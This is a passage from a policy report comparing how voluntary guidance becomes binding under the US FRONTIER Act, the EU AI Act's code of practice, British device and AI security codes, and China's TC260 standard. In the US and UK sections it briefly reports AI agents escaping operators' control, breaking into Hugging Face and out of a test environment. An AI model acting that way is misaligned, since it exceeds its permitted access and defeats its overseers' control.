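This would easily have given CAISSI's guidance practical force, because a verifier that wanted a licence from CAISSI would have studied its guidelines and copied them into its plan. The arrangement could also have led to another case like *Appalachian Power*, because the same staff would have written advice they called voluntary and judged applicants who had not followed it.

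The July bill separates the two jobs by moving licensing to the Under Secretary. This makes it easier to tell advice from law, but the regulator would begin without CAISSI's testing experience. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office's only basis is one line in the bill's definitions. Capacity also matters a lot, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes about a separate proposal. Under that proposal, CAISSI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISSI could keep up with new models.

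Preemption changed as well. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of its preemption. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. The office also welcomed the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, whereas the 2015 privacy draft never won over its critics in this way.

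On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad safety bill. The effect on NIST's guidance depends largely on whether the final text requires an official to "consider", "incorporate" or "conform to" existing practices. A summary or an outline can't establish that wording, so the July bill remains the best evidence of how guidance would enter federal law.

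### CAISSI and the White House

According to the Associated Press, CAISSI's staff were asked to report informally to the White House. If Congress or a regulator gives CAISSI's texts legal force, it matters who can influence what they say.

CAISSI answers through NIST to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, so it never had a central bank's independence. The White House has also influenced NIST's texts before, openly telling the agency in the 2025 AI Action Plan what to remove from its risk management framework. The request reported by the Associated Press is weaker evidence of interference than that instruction, because staff could report to the White House without changing any document. But an informal channel is harder to check, because there might be no public record if an official asked CAISSI to go easy on one company's model or be tough on another's.

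The report weakens the case for giving legal force to CAISSI's judgements about individual companies, and for dynamic references to its texts, much more than it weakens the case for basing regulations on CAISSI's published methods. A reader can check the formula for a standard error without trusting the agency that recommends it, and critics can challenge a bad method during rulemaking, before it becomes binding. CAISSI's verdict on a particular model is much harder to check, especially when the tests are secret.

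Moving powers to the new Under Secretary wouldn't solve the problem. The commerce secretary would appoint that official, apparently without a Senate vote. Notice and comment would expose the regulations to public argument and judicial review, but the safe harbour for verifiers would still depend on recommendations that the Under Secretary could change alone. If Congress wanted to protect the safe harbour from political pressure, it could delete "guidelines, or recommendations" and leave only "regulations".

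### After the November elections

Congress has not enacted any of these bills. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which looks very unlikely. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

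Senate leaders were discussing a different approach, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It included a duty of care for developers, a government power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws. They had published no text by mid-September. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify models. A duty of care could give CAISI's guidance force as evidence in court, even if the statute didn't mention it.

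Pressure for binding rules has grown since the summer. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency would not be enough without mandatory government standards. They also asked Congress to let states go further than the federal minimum, so preemption remains as divisive as in 2015.

Democrats will control Congress from January and plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver them. But Trump can veto the bills, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter regulation. Overriding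 a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has a better chance than most. The FRONTIER Act might also be easier for Trump to accept than a licensing law, because it licenses verifiers rather than models. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to refuse the filing. Trump's advisers may still object to the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model, which goes well beyond the voluntary review Trump ordered in June.

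## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then commissioned a voluntary code of practice to go with it, while the US Congress is still debating a statute to back voluntary frameworks. The code is for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that sell or otherwise make available in the European market models capable of many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. No provider has to sign the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot fine anyone merely for departing from it. But providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they don't.

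### What the Act requires and where the code fits

Every provider must document how it trained and tested its model and what the tests found. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the documentation duties, unless the models pose a systemic risk.

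A model poses a systemic risk, roughly, if it is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. Providers of these models must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to evaluate the model, including with red-team tests, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't name any.

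Until a European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply with both articles. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds information or access to its model, or fails to follow the Commission's orders. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

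The AI Act does not list breaking the code as a ground for a fine. California's SB 53 is stricter, because a large developer that breaks a promise in its own safety framework violates the statute. When the Commission sets the size of a European fine, however, it must take into account the commitments the provider made in the code. The Act leaves open whether they count for or against the provider. They could reasonably support a lower fine for a company that made an honest effort to keep them, and a higher one for a company that signed and did nothing.

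### Who wrote it and who signed

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in autumn 2024. The 13 experts took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, which reprints the Commission's announcement. The experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts. Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third, according to dig.watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

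The experts delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the providers' duties began to apply. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider, while the one on safety and security concerns only the few whose models pose a systemic risk. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the code's description of itself as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

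The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assessed the code and found it adequate. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. All seven were still on the Commission's list in September 2026, although it had shrunk to 21 companies. The list also includes Anthropic, but not the large Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are among the best available.

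Before the first list of signatories came out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. As the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties; Meta must do so for all the duties the code covers.

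### Why a code is weaker than a standard

The code is meant to be temporary. In the long term, the Act relies on harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman explains, the EU has tended to put only essential requirements into product legislation and leave the technical details to these standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, *Article 40* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives those who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers.

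A signatory can offer the code as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, but the Commission does not have to presume that the signatory complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus, states in its preamble that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gets this wrong, describing EU regulators as assuming that providers who follow the code meet the Act.

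In practice, the Commission would struggle to justify fining a provider for carefully following the code after the Commission itself had called it adequate, because EU courts protect expectations that an authority has deliberately encouraged. A fine would be easier to justify if the provider had followed the code mechanically while ignoring a danger that its drafters hadn't thought of.

If standardisation fails, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. The Act calls these rules common specifications, and the European Commission's *Article 41* allows them for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems. A provider that follows them also gets a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, according to Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications*. This is harder than showing "adequate" means,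 because the provider has to match a specific text. Common specifications therefore come closer than anything else in the Act to requiring providers to follow a particular technical document.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that doesn't fit the request or neglects fundamental rights. *Article 41 common specifications* also requires that no suitable standard has been published or is expected within a reasonable time. So the Commission could not copy the Network's advice on testing into a common specification next month, even if every member state wanted it to.

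### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The standards are very late. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the first set by April 2025. Public consultation began only on 30 October 2025, with a draft on quality management, according to Longterm Wiki's *Standardisation of the AI Act*. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, governance and who may take part. He reports that the delay did not surprise many of the people doing the work.

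These standards mainly cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or lending, so a standard for the most advanced general-purpose models is probably even further off. The code could therefore keep its temporary role for years.

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because companies did not have the voluntary standards they needed to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. That doesn't prove that the code kept these duties on schedule, but it must have helped that 13 experts had finished a usable text in under ten months.

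The Omnibus also removed one way of strengthening the code. Previously, as artificialintelligenceact.eu records, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes, and give it "general validity within the Union". Approval probably wouldn't have made the code law for everyone, as some people hoped and others feared it would. The same phrase appears in the EU's data protection regulation, where it makes an approved code usable across the EU without binding companies that stay out. If it meant the same thing here, approval would not have bound Meta either.

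Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although there is no procedure for approving one. The preamble to the Omnibus sensibly suggests that providers can rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Under Article 56, if the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may set common rules for the Article 53 and 55 duties by implementing act. For example, if the current code proved useless against AI agents that escape their operators' control, the Commission could reassess it, find it inadequate and write binding rules without waiting for standards from CEN and CENELEC. Providers therefore have some reason to keep the code credible, because mandatory rules could replace it.

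### What changed in August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions providers about how they assess and mitigate risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers to use these dialogues first and planned to intensify them after 2 August.

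If dialogue with a provider fails, the AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model to run its own evaluations, order the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For models already on the market before August 2025, the rules become enforceable in August 2027.

Signatories to the code have an advantage. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhered to the code. In guidelines from the same month, it suggested that other providers compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information and access. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories intended to keep their application of the code consistent.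 Meta has no seat on the taskforce while it refuses to sign.

### Two providers defend the same test

Two hypothetical companies, one in Lyon that signed the code and one in Seoul that didn't, each sell a model with systemic risk in the EU. Each tested its model on 100 hacking tasks and had planned to add stronger safeguards if the model succeeded at 65% or more. Both models succeeded at 60, so neither company added any. The AI Office notices that with only 100 tasks the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and it asks both companies to justify their evaluations.

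The company in Lyon has to show that it complied with the code. The code requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes in its best-practice document. So the company would produce evidence that the tasks measure real hacking ability, and records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. It would also have to explain why it relied on a score so close to its own limit. It does not have to defend the code's approach to evaluation, because the Commission has already accepted it.

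The company in Seoul must first show that its method is an adequate way to meet Article 55, and then that it followed the method. To show adequacy, it must explain why its protocol counts as standardised and reflects the state of the art. It could borrow heavily from the code without signing it, and the Commission could hardly call the borrowed parts inadequate. It could also point out that it followed the Network's document. The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, so it would have trouble dismissing that advice as unorthodox. But the document leaves out red-team testing, which Article 55 requires, so the company would need another authority for that part.

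If the company in Seoul had run 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the uncertainty range around its 60% result would no longer reach its limit, and its evidence on this point would be better than the signatory's. Signing the code makes an evaluation easier to explain to the AI Office but does not strengthen the evaluation itself.

If neither company's answer satisfies the AI Office, each could be fined up to 3% of turnover for infringing Article 55. Each could also be fined, up to the same limit, for giving misleading answers, even if its evaluation was sound. The company in Lyon would not have infringed the Act just because its records fell short of the code. It could still try to prove compliance in another way, though that would be awkward after promising to use the code.

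### How an institute's advice could acquire force

Guidance from AI institutes is most likely to become binding in the EU through the phrase "reflecting the state of the art" in Article 55. When an institute publishes a better method and evaluators adopt it, the state of the art changes, and so does the duty under Article 55. The phrase works like the dynamic reference to NIST's Profile in Texas law, but it doesn't name a publisher, so no single agency can change European duties by posting a new edition. The Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice, would have to decide whether a new method had become the state of the art or was only one institute's preference.

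Tying obligations to the state of the art, rather than to a named document, leaves providers less certain about what they must do. A provider can look up the latest edition of a document, but experts disagree from month to month about the state of the art in testing AI agents. The Network's documents help most where they record agreement among its members, and much less on open questions, where a provider is most likely to get into trouble.

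Nonbinding advice can also affect companies through the code. Validity and reproducibility are broad terms, and the Network's recommendations on holding back questions and reporting uncertainty make them more specific. The AI Office could apply these recommendations without amending the code. If it asked every signatory the same question about confidence intervals in its compliance dialogues, most companies would report them unprompted after a few rounds. An American court might object if a US agency did this too rigidly, as the court did in *Appalachian Power*. The AI Office faces a similar limit because the Act entitles providers to use other adequate means, so the Office can't treat one method as the only lawful one.

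A provider could also make advice binding on itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, a provider in talks with the Commission over a systemic risk can offer to take measures against it, and the Commission can make the offer binding. For example, an American company whose agent had broken out of a test environment might offer to follow the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. If the Commission made that offer binding, the practices would be compulsory for the company in Europe but voluntary in the United States. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a similar power over AI systems, such as a chatbot run by the developer of its underlying model. A company that breaks a binding commitment of this kind risks a fine, plus daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

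A binding commitment has the most force of these routes but the narrowest reach, because it covers one company and usually comes after something has gone wrong. Harmonised standards would apply to every provider and could include the institutes' methods if CEN and CENELEC agreed to them, but judging by the record so far, that would probably take years.

Article 53 gives the Commission a more direct power over measurements of computing power and energy use. It can set binding rules for how providers measure and calculate these for their documentation. If an institute devised a good way to count training operations, the Commission could make it compulsory for every provider under the documentation duty. Congress or a state legislature would need to pass a law to do the same. However, the Commission's power doesn't cover tests of what a model can do, which are the institutes' main subject.

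CAISI has a mandate to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so it might respond by keeping future Network documents vague or trying to limit them to areas where American companies already do well.

### Criticism of the code

No legislature voted on the code. Thirteen experts decided what a proper evaluation involves, and companies could face nine-figure fines based partly on their decision. Defenders reply that the European Parliament and the member states voted on the duties themselves, that the Commission and the Board checked the code against those duties, and that providers can use another method. These are good replies, but the Omnibus weakened the second. An implementing act would have required a vote by member states' representatives, and a company could have tried to challenge it in court. A published assessment requires only the Board's opinion, and judges may decide that it has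 no legal effect and so cannot be challenged. The change removed some of the code's formal force and some of the checks on it, but left its practical force about the same.

Objections to expert drafting apply even more strongly to the alternative, which is standards written by CEN and CENELEC. Both are private bodies, and the people Smith describes are still arguing over who may take part. Standards bodies also usually sell their texts, whereas anyone can download the code from the Commission's website. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give the public free access to several toy safety standards because they were part of EU law.

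Another criticism is that the industry had too much influence. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The experts needed to hear from providers, who know the most about how their models are tested in practice, but that is a reason to question them in public, where others can check the answers. Meta's refusal to sign is only weak evidence that the industry's influence was limited, because a company can win most of its arguments and still object to the result.

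Companies can decline to sign all or part of the code, though some critics also regard it as voluntary in name only. The Commission has made signing attractive, and it expects companies that don't sign to explain more fully how they comply with the Act. Still, Meta has stayed out since 2025 and xAI has signed only one of the three chapters, though the Act binds both companies whether or not they sign.

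Some companies are freer than others to decline to sign the code. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and nearly all of them can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to show the AI Office that they comply in some other way. The transparency and copyright chapters also apply to far smaller firms. For a start-up with no legal department, signing is by far the cheapest way to find out what the Commission wants, so it will probably sign whether or not it agrees with the code.

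## The British device security code that became law

The British government published a voluntary security code for household devices in October 2018, decided that too few manufacturers were following it, and made part of it compulsory from April 2024. The EU took the opposite order with its AI Act, passing the law before commissioning a voluntary code. In January 2025 the British government published a similar security code for AI, which has become a European standard but not a law.

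### From code to statute

The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) covers the "internet of things" (IoT), meaning ordinary products that connect to the internet, such as baby monitors, door locks and televisions. Many of these products were sold with the same username and password, often "admin" for both. Anyone who knew the password could take over thousands of devices and make them flood a website with traffic until it stopped working.

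Most of the code's thirteen guidelines describe a result and leave the method to the company. The drafters put three at the top, on default passwords, vulnerability reports and software updates, because they expected these to improve security the most in the short term. Only those three became legal duties. The other ten, which include encrypting data and checking a device's software for tampering, are still advice.

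The code then went to ETSI, a standards body based in France whose members include companies and governments. ETSI kept the thirteen-part structure and announced the resulting standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020 (ETSI, 2020). Unlike many standards bodies, ETSI lets anyone read its standards for free, including small manufacturers.

By that time the government had decided to legislate. It began consulting on compulsory rules in May 2019, seven months after publishing the code, and announced in January 2020 that it would put the top three guidelines into law. Ministers later took more precise wording from the European standard, but the standard wasn't why they decided to legislate.

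The compliance figures the government cited came from the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. About one manufacturer in ten had a public way to report vulnerabilities in 2018, and about one in five did by 2020. This measures only one of the thirteen guidelines, but setting up a contact page costs almost nothing, so the four in five manufacturers that hadn't done it were unlikely to be following the more expensive guidelines. Shoppers couldn't push them to improve either, because they couldn't tell by looking at a camera in a shop whether its password was bad.

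The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act received Royal Assent in December 2022, and ministers signed the detailed regulations on 14 September 2023, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. Manufacturers, importers and distributors had to comply from 29 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Regulations* (2024). The whole process took five and a half years.

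### How much of the code survived

The wording of the three guidelines changed at each stage. The last column below comes from the UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023).

| Subject | 2018 code | 2020 standard | 2023 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | "unique and not resettable to any universal factory default value" | "unique per device or defined by the user", once the device is out of its factory state | "unique per product" or "defined by the user", and not easy to guess |
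| Vulnerability reports | A "public point of contact", and action on reports "in a timely manner" | A published policy with a contact and timelines for replies | "at least one point of contact", and when the reporter will receive a reply and status updates |
| Updates | Timely updates, and a published minimum support period with reasons for its length | A published support period, among many other provisions on updates | "The defined support period must be published" |

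The password rule carried over into law most fully. The regulations improve on the code by banning passwords that differ by only a digit or two, such as "password1" and "password2". They are looser in allowing a device to start with a shared password if the buyer has to replace it during set-up.

The other two duties became much weaker in the law. Under the 2018 code, companies were supposed to act on reports of vulnerabilities, and its notes gave 90 days as the usual limit. Under the regulations, a manufacturer must publish when it will reply but has no deadline for fixing the fault. The code also called for timely updates, while the law requires only a statement of how long updates will continue. A company could sell a doorbell with three months of support and comply, provided it published the end date and didn't later move it earlier. The drafters kept the parts that an official can check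 by reading a website and dropped those that require judging how well a company maintains its software.

The maximum penalties are large for such modest rules. The act allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day while the breach continues. A manufacturer with revenue of £1 billion could be fined up to £40 million, before any daily fines.

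Manufacturers can satisfy the duties by following the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The regulations use only four of the standard's several dozen provisions, but a manufacturer that follows those four "is to be treated as complying". This is stronger than the EU's presumption of conformity because the regulator cannot rebut it.

### What has happened since 2024

The reference to EN 303 645 is static. It names version 2.1.1, dated 19 June 2020, although ETSI published a newer edition in 2024. Ministers kept the 2020 edition when they amended the regulations with effect from 4 December 2025, but they also allowed manufacturers to comply by relying on a current security label from Japan's or Singapore's government scheme. Keeping the old edition does little harm because advice about passwords ages slowly, whereas a six-year-old text on testing AI agents would be close to useless.

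It is too early to say how much safer the law has made British homes. The government has until the end of April 2029 to publish its first review. Ministers can add security requirements by regulation, which needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament but not a new act. The regulations still contain only the original three requirements.

That could change. The government promised in its budget on 28 October 2026 to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, and expanding the 2022 act is one option, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). A Commons committee had already urged ministers in November 2025 to make another voluntary code, on software security, legally binding. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such liability, arguing that it would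 stifle innovation. Device makers are more scattered than software companies and had less to lose from a rule about passwords.

### The AI code and its standards

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) inherited the device work from the culture department. On 31 January 2025 it published its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), which it wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Like the device code, it has thirteen parts, from training staff about threats to disposing of old models safely. Hunton's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* confirms that compliance is voluntary.

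Of the 123 responses to the government's consultation, 80% supported its approach and 11% opposed it, according to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. But supporting a voluntary code commits a company to very little, so these figures are a poor guide to how industry would respond to a bill.

DSIT planned from the start to send the AI code to ETSI, and DSIT (2025) promised to update its own text to match whatever ETSI produced. In spring 2025, ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, and a guide to implementing it, TR 104 128. It then turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. The AI code took about a year to become a European standard, compared with twenty months for the device code.

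No British statute appears to refer to any of these documents. EN 304 223 is also not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, so following it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity with the Act. Similarly, in 2021 ETSI considered the device standard unsuitable as a harmonised standard under EU rules for radio equipment, but useful to anyone writing one.

The 2022 act already covers some AI products incidentally. A talking toy that runs on a language model is a connectable product, so its manufacturer must publish a contact for security reports and state how long the toy will receive security updates. The act does not cover the same model when it is offered on a website.

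### Which AI recommendations could an inspector check?

To check whether a £30 camera complies with the device law, an inspector can buy two, set them up and compare the passwords, then look on the manufacturer's website for a contact address and a support period. She needs no access to the company's engineers or source code, and two inspectors would nearly always reach the same answer. For harder cases, ETSI (2021) published a specification for testing devices against the standard.

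A few of the AI code's recommendations are about as easy:

- Developers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is almost the same as the device duty.
- Developers that share a model's components should also release cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. An inspector can compute the hash herself and compare it.
- Companies that run AI systems should tell users how they will use and store their data. An inspector can check that the notice exists, though not that it is true.

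Most of the code's other recommendations are much harder to check. They include assessing threats, testing systems before release and monitoring their behaviour afterwards. An inspector could ask for a document showing that a company had done each of these, but judging whether it had done them well would take specialists and access to the model. The developer also runs the model on its own servers and may change it within a day of the inspection, whereas a camera held by the inspector stays the same unless somebody updates it.

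Unlike a check for shared passwords, AI tests also seldom give a yes-or-no answer, because a model's test score is only an estimate. The Network's recommendation to report uncertainty would suit a device-style law better than its other advice, because anyone can see whether a safety score comes with a confidence interval. Checking that the developer calculated the interval properly is harder, but possible if the developer also publishes its method and the number of tasks.

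If Parliament copied the device law for AI, it might choose the duties that are easiest to check and leave out the ones that matter most. This was less of a problem with devices, because the worst flaw, shared passwords, was also among the easiest to detect. The most serious AI problems are harder to check for. A disclosure policy is worth having, but it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. Incident reporting is probably the best compromise, since it produces useful information and a regulator can at least check the timing of the reports it receives. It will still miss incidents that a company hides or never notices.

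The 2018 code ranked its recommendations, so when ministers wanted a short law, they already had a list of what to put in it. AI institutes could make legislators' jobs easier by ranking their own recommendations.

### Plans for a British AI law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, planned to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute now called UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Neither has happened, and in November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

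UK AISI therefore has no power to demand a model before release, make a developer report an incident or stop a launch. It depends on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including these, and recommended measures to close each one. Committees can't make law, but the government normally replies to their reports within two months.

Ministers have been moving cautiously in that direction. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave UK AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to MPs the same day, Narayan (2026) argued that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. He didn't announce an AI bill. Breese (2026), in *UK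 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

For now, the government is using a bill it had already introduced for other reasons. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly concerns operators of essential services and their suppliers, who would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed using the bill and the wider cyber rules to address AI systems that escape human control, and to find ways of reporting near misses. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, with regulations and an industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber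 threats*.

Commentators disagree about how far that amendment reaches. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if a British energy company used an American model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect it, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. Martin wrote a few days later that the bill stopped short of placing obligations on software developers. Both could be right, because a clause that lets ministers make rules imposes few duties until those rules are made. The regulations will matter more than the clause, as they did with devices, where the act itself contained no rule about passwords.

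Smith also warns that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose access to them, which is a fair concern for a country without a leading general-purpose developer of its own. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so other rules or commercial decisions must have caused the delays there, and the figures don't measure how much a new law would add.

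The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If ministers gain powers over AI suppliers, EN 304 223 would be an obvious text to cite in the regulations, because British officials wrote the first version and companies have had time to read it.

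Giving UK AISI powers of its own is a harder choice. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Developers may share less with an institute that can use what it learns against them. But they can already refuse to share anything, and the institute has no recourse if they do. Parliament could give the power to demand access to a separate regulator and leave the testing to UK AISI, much as the FRONTIER Act would separate CAISSI from the American licensing office. This would only partly protect the institute's relationships with developers, who would know that the two bodies talk to each other.

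## China's generative AI security standard and the filing system

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a technical document on AI called TC260-003. No law required companies to follow it, but they already needed a regulator's acceptance to release chatbots to the public, and the document set out what to test and what score to reach. It therefore gained practical force within months, whereas Britain needed an act of Parliament and five and a half years to make part of its device code compulsory.

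### From the 2023 measures to a national standard

In July 2023, seven Chinese ministries and agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The draft would have required an assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The measures don't apply to AI that a company or university develops and uses without offering it to the public.

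Article 17 requires providers to do the assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but doesn't cite any technical text. None of the 24 articles specifies how many questions a company should put to its model or how many bad answers are too many.

TC260 supplied the numbers, publishing *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) on 11 October, eight weeks after the measures took effect, and the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February. Under the final version, companies making a filing should assess their services by its methods and submit the report, and regulators can use the document as a reference for judging safety. The link between the law and the tests therefore comes from the committee's document rather than from the law itself.

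The committee then turned the document into a national standard. A draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), came out in May 2024. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, is dated 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025, according to the Chinese text of the agency's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* (2025). The introduction lists support for filing as one of the standard's purposes.

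### Recommended and mandatory standards

"GB" stands for *guobiao*, or national standard, and the "T" marks a standard as recommended. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow a GB standard and may not sell products that fail it, while the state only encourages them to adopt a GB/T standard. China issued a mandatory standard for the safety of highly automated driving systems in August 2026, according to the National Engineering Research Centre for Industrial Control System Security's *Weekly Industry News* (2026), but it has not issued one for chatbots.

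A recommended standard can become compulsory if a regulation or contract requires it. Even without such a requirement, it can bind a company if an official who can hold up the company's launch uses it as a checklist. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise judged that the standard was not legally binding but might become binding in practice.

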